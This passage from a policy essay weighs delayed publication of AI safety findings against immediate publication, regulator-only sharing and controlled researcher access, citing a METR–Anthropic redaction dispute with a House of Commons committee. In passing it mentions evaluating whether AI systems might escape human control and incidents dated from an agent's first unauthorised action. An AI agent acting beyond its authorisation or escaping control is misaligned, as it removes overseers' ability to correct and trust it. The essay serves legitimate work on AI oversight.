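The most serious objection to delayed publication is that the findings come too late to protect anyone. This applies mainly to warnings, which the schedule doesn't delay. It is a weaker objection to delaying the details, as long as a regulator can read them and act. The case for immediate publication is much stronger if the regulator has no power to restrict a model or no staff who understand the details, because the public then bears the risk with nobody checking on its behalf.

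Renewals may also become routine, as they have for American patent secrecy orders. An outer limit prevents this for commercial information, and publishing the number of renewals would show whether the regulator was approving them automatically. A later rule change could still extend the limit or cancel a release, as happened with old trial documents in the European Union, but a legislature would have to make the change openly.

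Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A developer that never tests whether its model can design a virus has no damaging result to disclose. The law could require certain tests, but it can't list every test an engineer might think to run. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour from legal liability for what companies report, which would probably help most with voluntary tests. The earlier ideas for rewarding disclosure might also help.

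Developers withhold some safety findings when they have no duty to disclose them. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites limited anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that AI laboratories leave some safety research unpublished, partly for public relations reasons, and hold other work under long embargoes. A fair assessment of delayed publication would therefore compare it with a system in which developers already keep some findings to themselves.

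Engineers may also write more cautiously if they expect their words to be published. Members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee seem to have spoken more guardedly once they knew that transcripts would be released. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the presence of evaluators could lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. A release rule can reduce this effect by relying on material that nobody writes for an audience, such as test scores, automatic logs and the model's transcripts. Opinions and internal messages could stay confidential for longer. Employees would still be somewhat less candid, though nobody knows by how much.

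The exception for hazards that never fade is necessary, but developers will be tempted to use it for ordinary secrets. The regulator should therefore decide passage by passage what qualifies, with advice from experts who don't work for the developer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) shows how such a group might work in academic publishing. It suggests that a machine-learning conference sort papers making safety claims into three groups. Authors would normally publish their supporting material. If publication would create a risk of misuse, a small confidential panel would review the material instead. If even a panel couldn't see it, the paper could still appear, but with a visible label and a weaker claim. A regulator could similarly give less weight to a developer's assurance when the evidence for it remains secret.

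Developers could also manipulate the start date by calling a test unfinished, renaming a model, or avoiding a formal decision that an event was an incident. Starting each period from something a computer records automatically, such as the last test run or the agent's first unauthorised action, would make this harder. If the records give different dates, the earliest should count. The sample schedule and SB 53 share a weakness, because both have deadlines that run from discovery. A final deadline, such as a year after the incident for the basic facts, limits what a company gains by not looking for incidents, but it doesn't help if the company never discovers the incident.

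### Alternatives to delay

Immediate publication is the simplest alternative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that readers can form their own views. Cotra's argument starts from the lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, which means that an evaluator's overall verdict depends heavily on judgment.

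Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Competing companies could copy one another's safety methods, whose details are hard to share privately because of legal and social barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid development, could help set standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access. If people are writing the standards now, these benefits depend on publishing quickly. After an 18-month delay, the evidence would describe models five doublings behind the ones the standards had to cover.

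In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, also wants companies to disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public can prepare. That is a good rule for headline results but less suitable for the details. Cotra accepts that limited capacity and intellectual property will always prevent full openness. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face hack, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

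Companies would also resist. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. Evaluators still need the companies' permission for access.

Giving the information only to a regulator avoids most of these difficulties, and companies have already accepted the principle. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes an international commitment by 16 companies. They promised public transparency unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and said they should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. This arrangement makes sense for the first weeks after an incident,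 but if it is permanent, it depends entirely on the quality of the regulator. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient must be able to protect the information, understand it and act on it impartially, and that governments will need significant time and talent to build this capacity.

Controlled access for researchers lets more people check the evidence without making it public. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, draws on existing examples to argue that regulators can open trade secrets to selected noncommercial users while blocking commercial uses. Morten calls these arrangements "gardens". Fan (2015), in *Private Data, Public Safety*, had earlier proposed a "bounded access" model for safety data held by companies.

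A university researcher might apply to study a set of AI incident files, read them in a secure room, and publish conclusions after a check for hazardous details. Unlike delayed publication, this works when the files lose their usefulness to the public faster than they lose their sensitivity, because the researcher can start immediately. It also suits questions that require files from more than one company, such as whether several developers have had the same kind of failure.

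Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division for AI. Governments would receive everything, including details of how developers train their models. Independent experts and other developers would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to read anyone else's. However, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a technique that makes a model safer can also be a commercially valuable part of its training.

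The openness of controlled access depends on its admission rules. A regulator might prefer researchers who rarely criticise it, and an admitted researcher might join a competitor a year later. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for evaluators, which would reduce the second problem but make the work less attractive to the few people who can do it. People without access still have to trust conclusions whose evidence they can't see.

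According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish all its safety information, so it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

A dispute in Britain shows where this arrangement falls short. METR had reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. On 27 November 2026, a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the unredacted version and repeating its concern about speeding up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to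 verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess, but gave no date for releasing any of the redacted material.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable because Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy concerns its competitors, and the committee does not compete with Anthropic. Members of Parliament could leak the report, but an agreed procedure for reading it would reduce that risk.

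A release date would work better combined with confidential access for the committee, which is examining the issue now and needs the evidence before it is published. Without a release date, the public would have to rely on the committee's judgment as well as METR's. Under the sample schedule, the committee could read the evidence this month, and the redacted passages would become public in late 2027, except any that Anthropic could show would still help a competitor.
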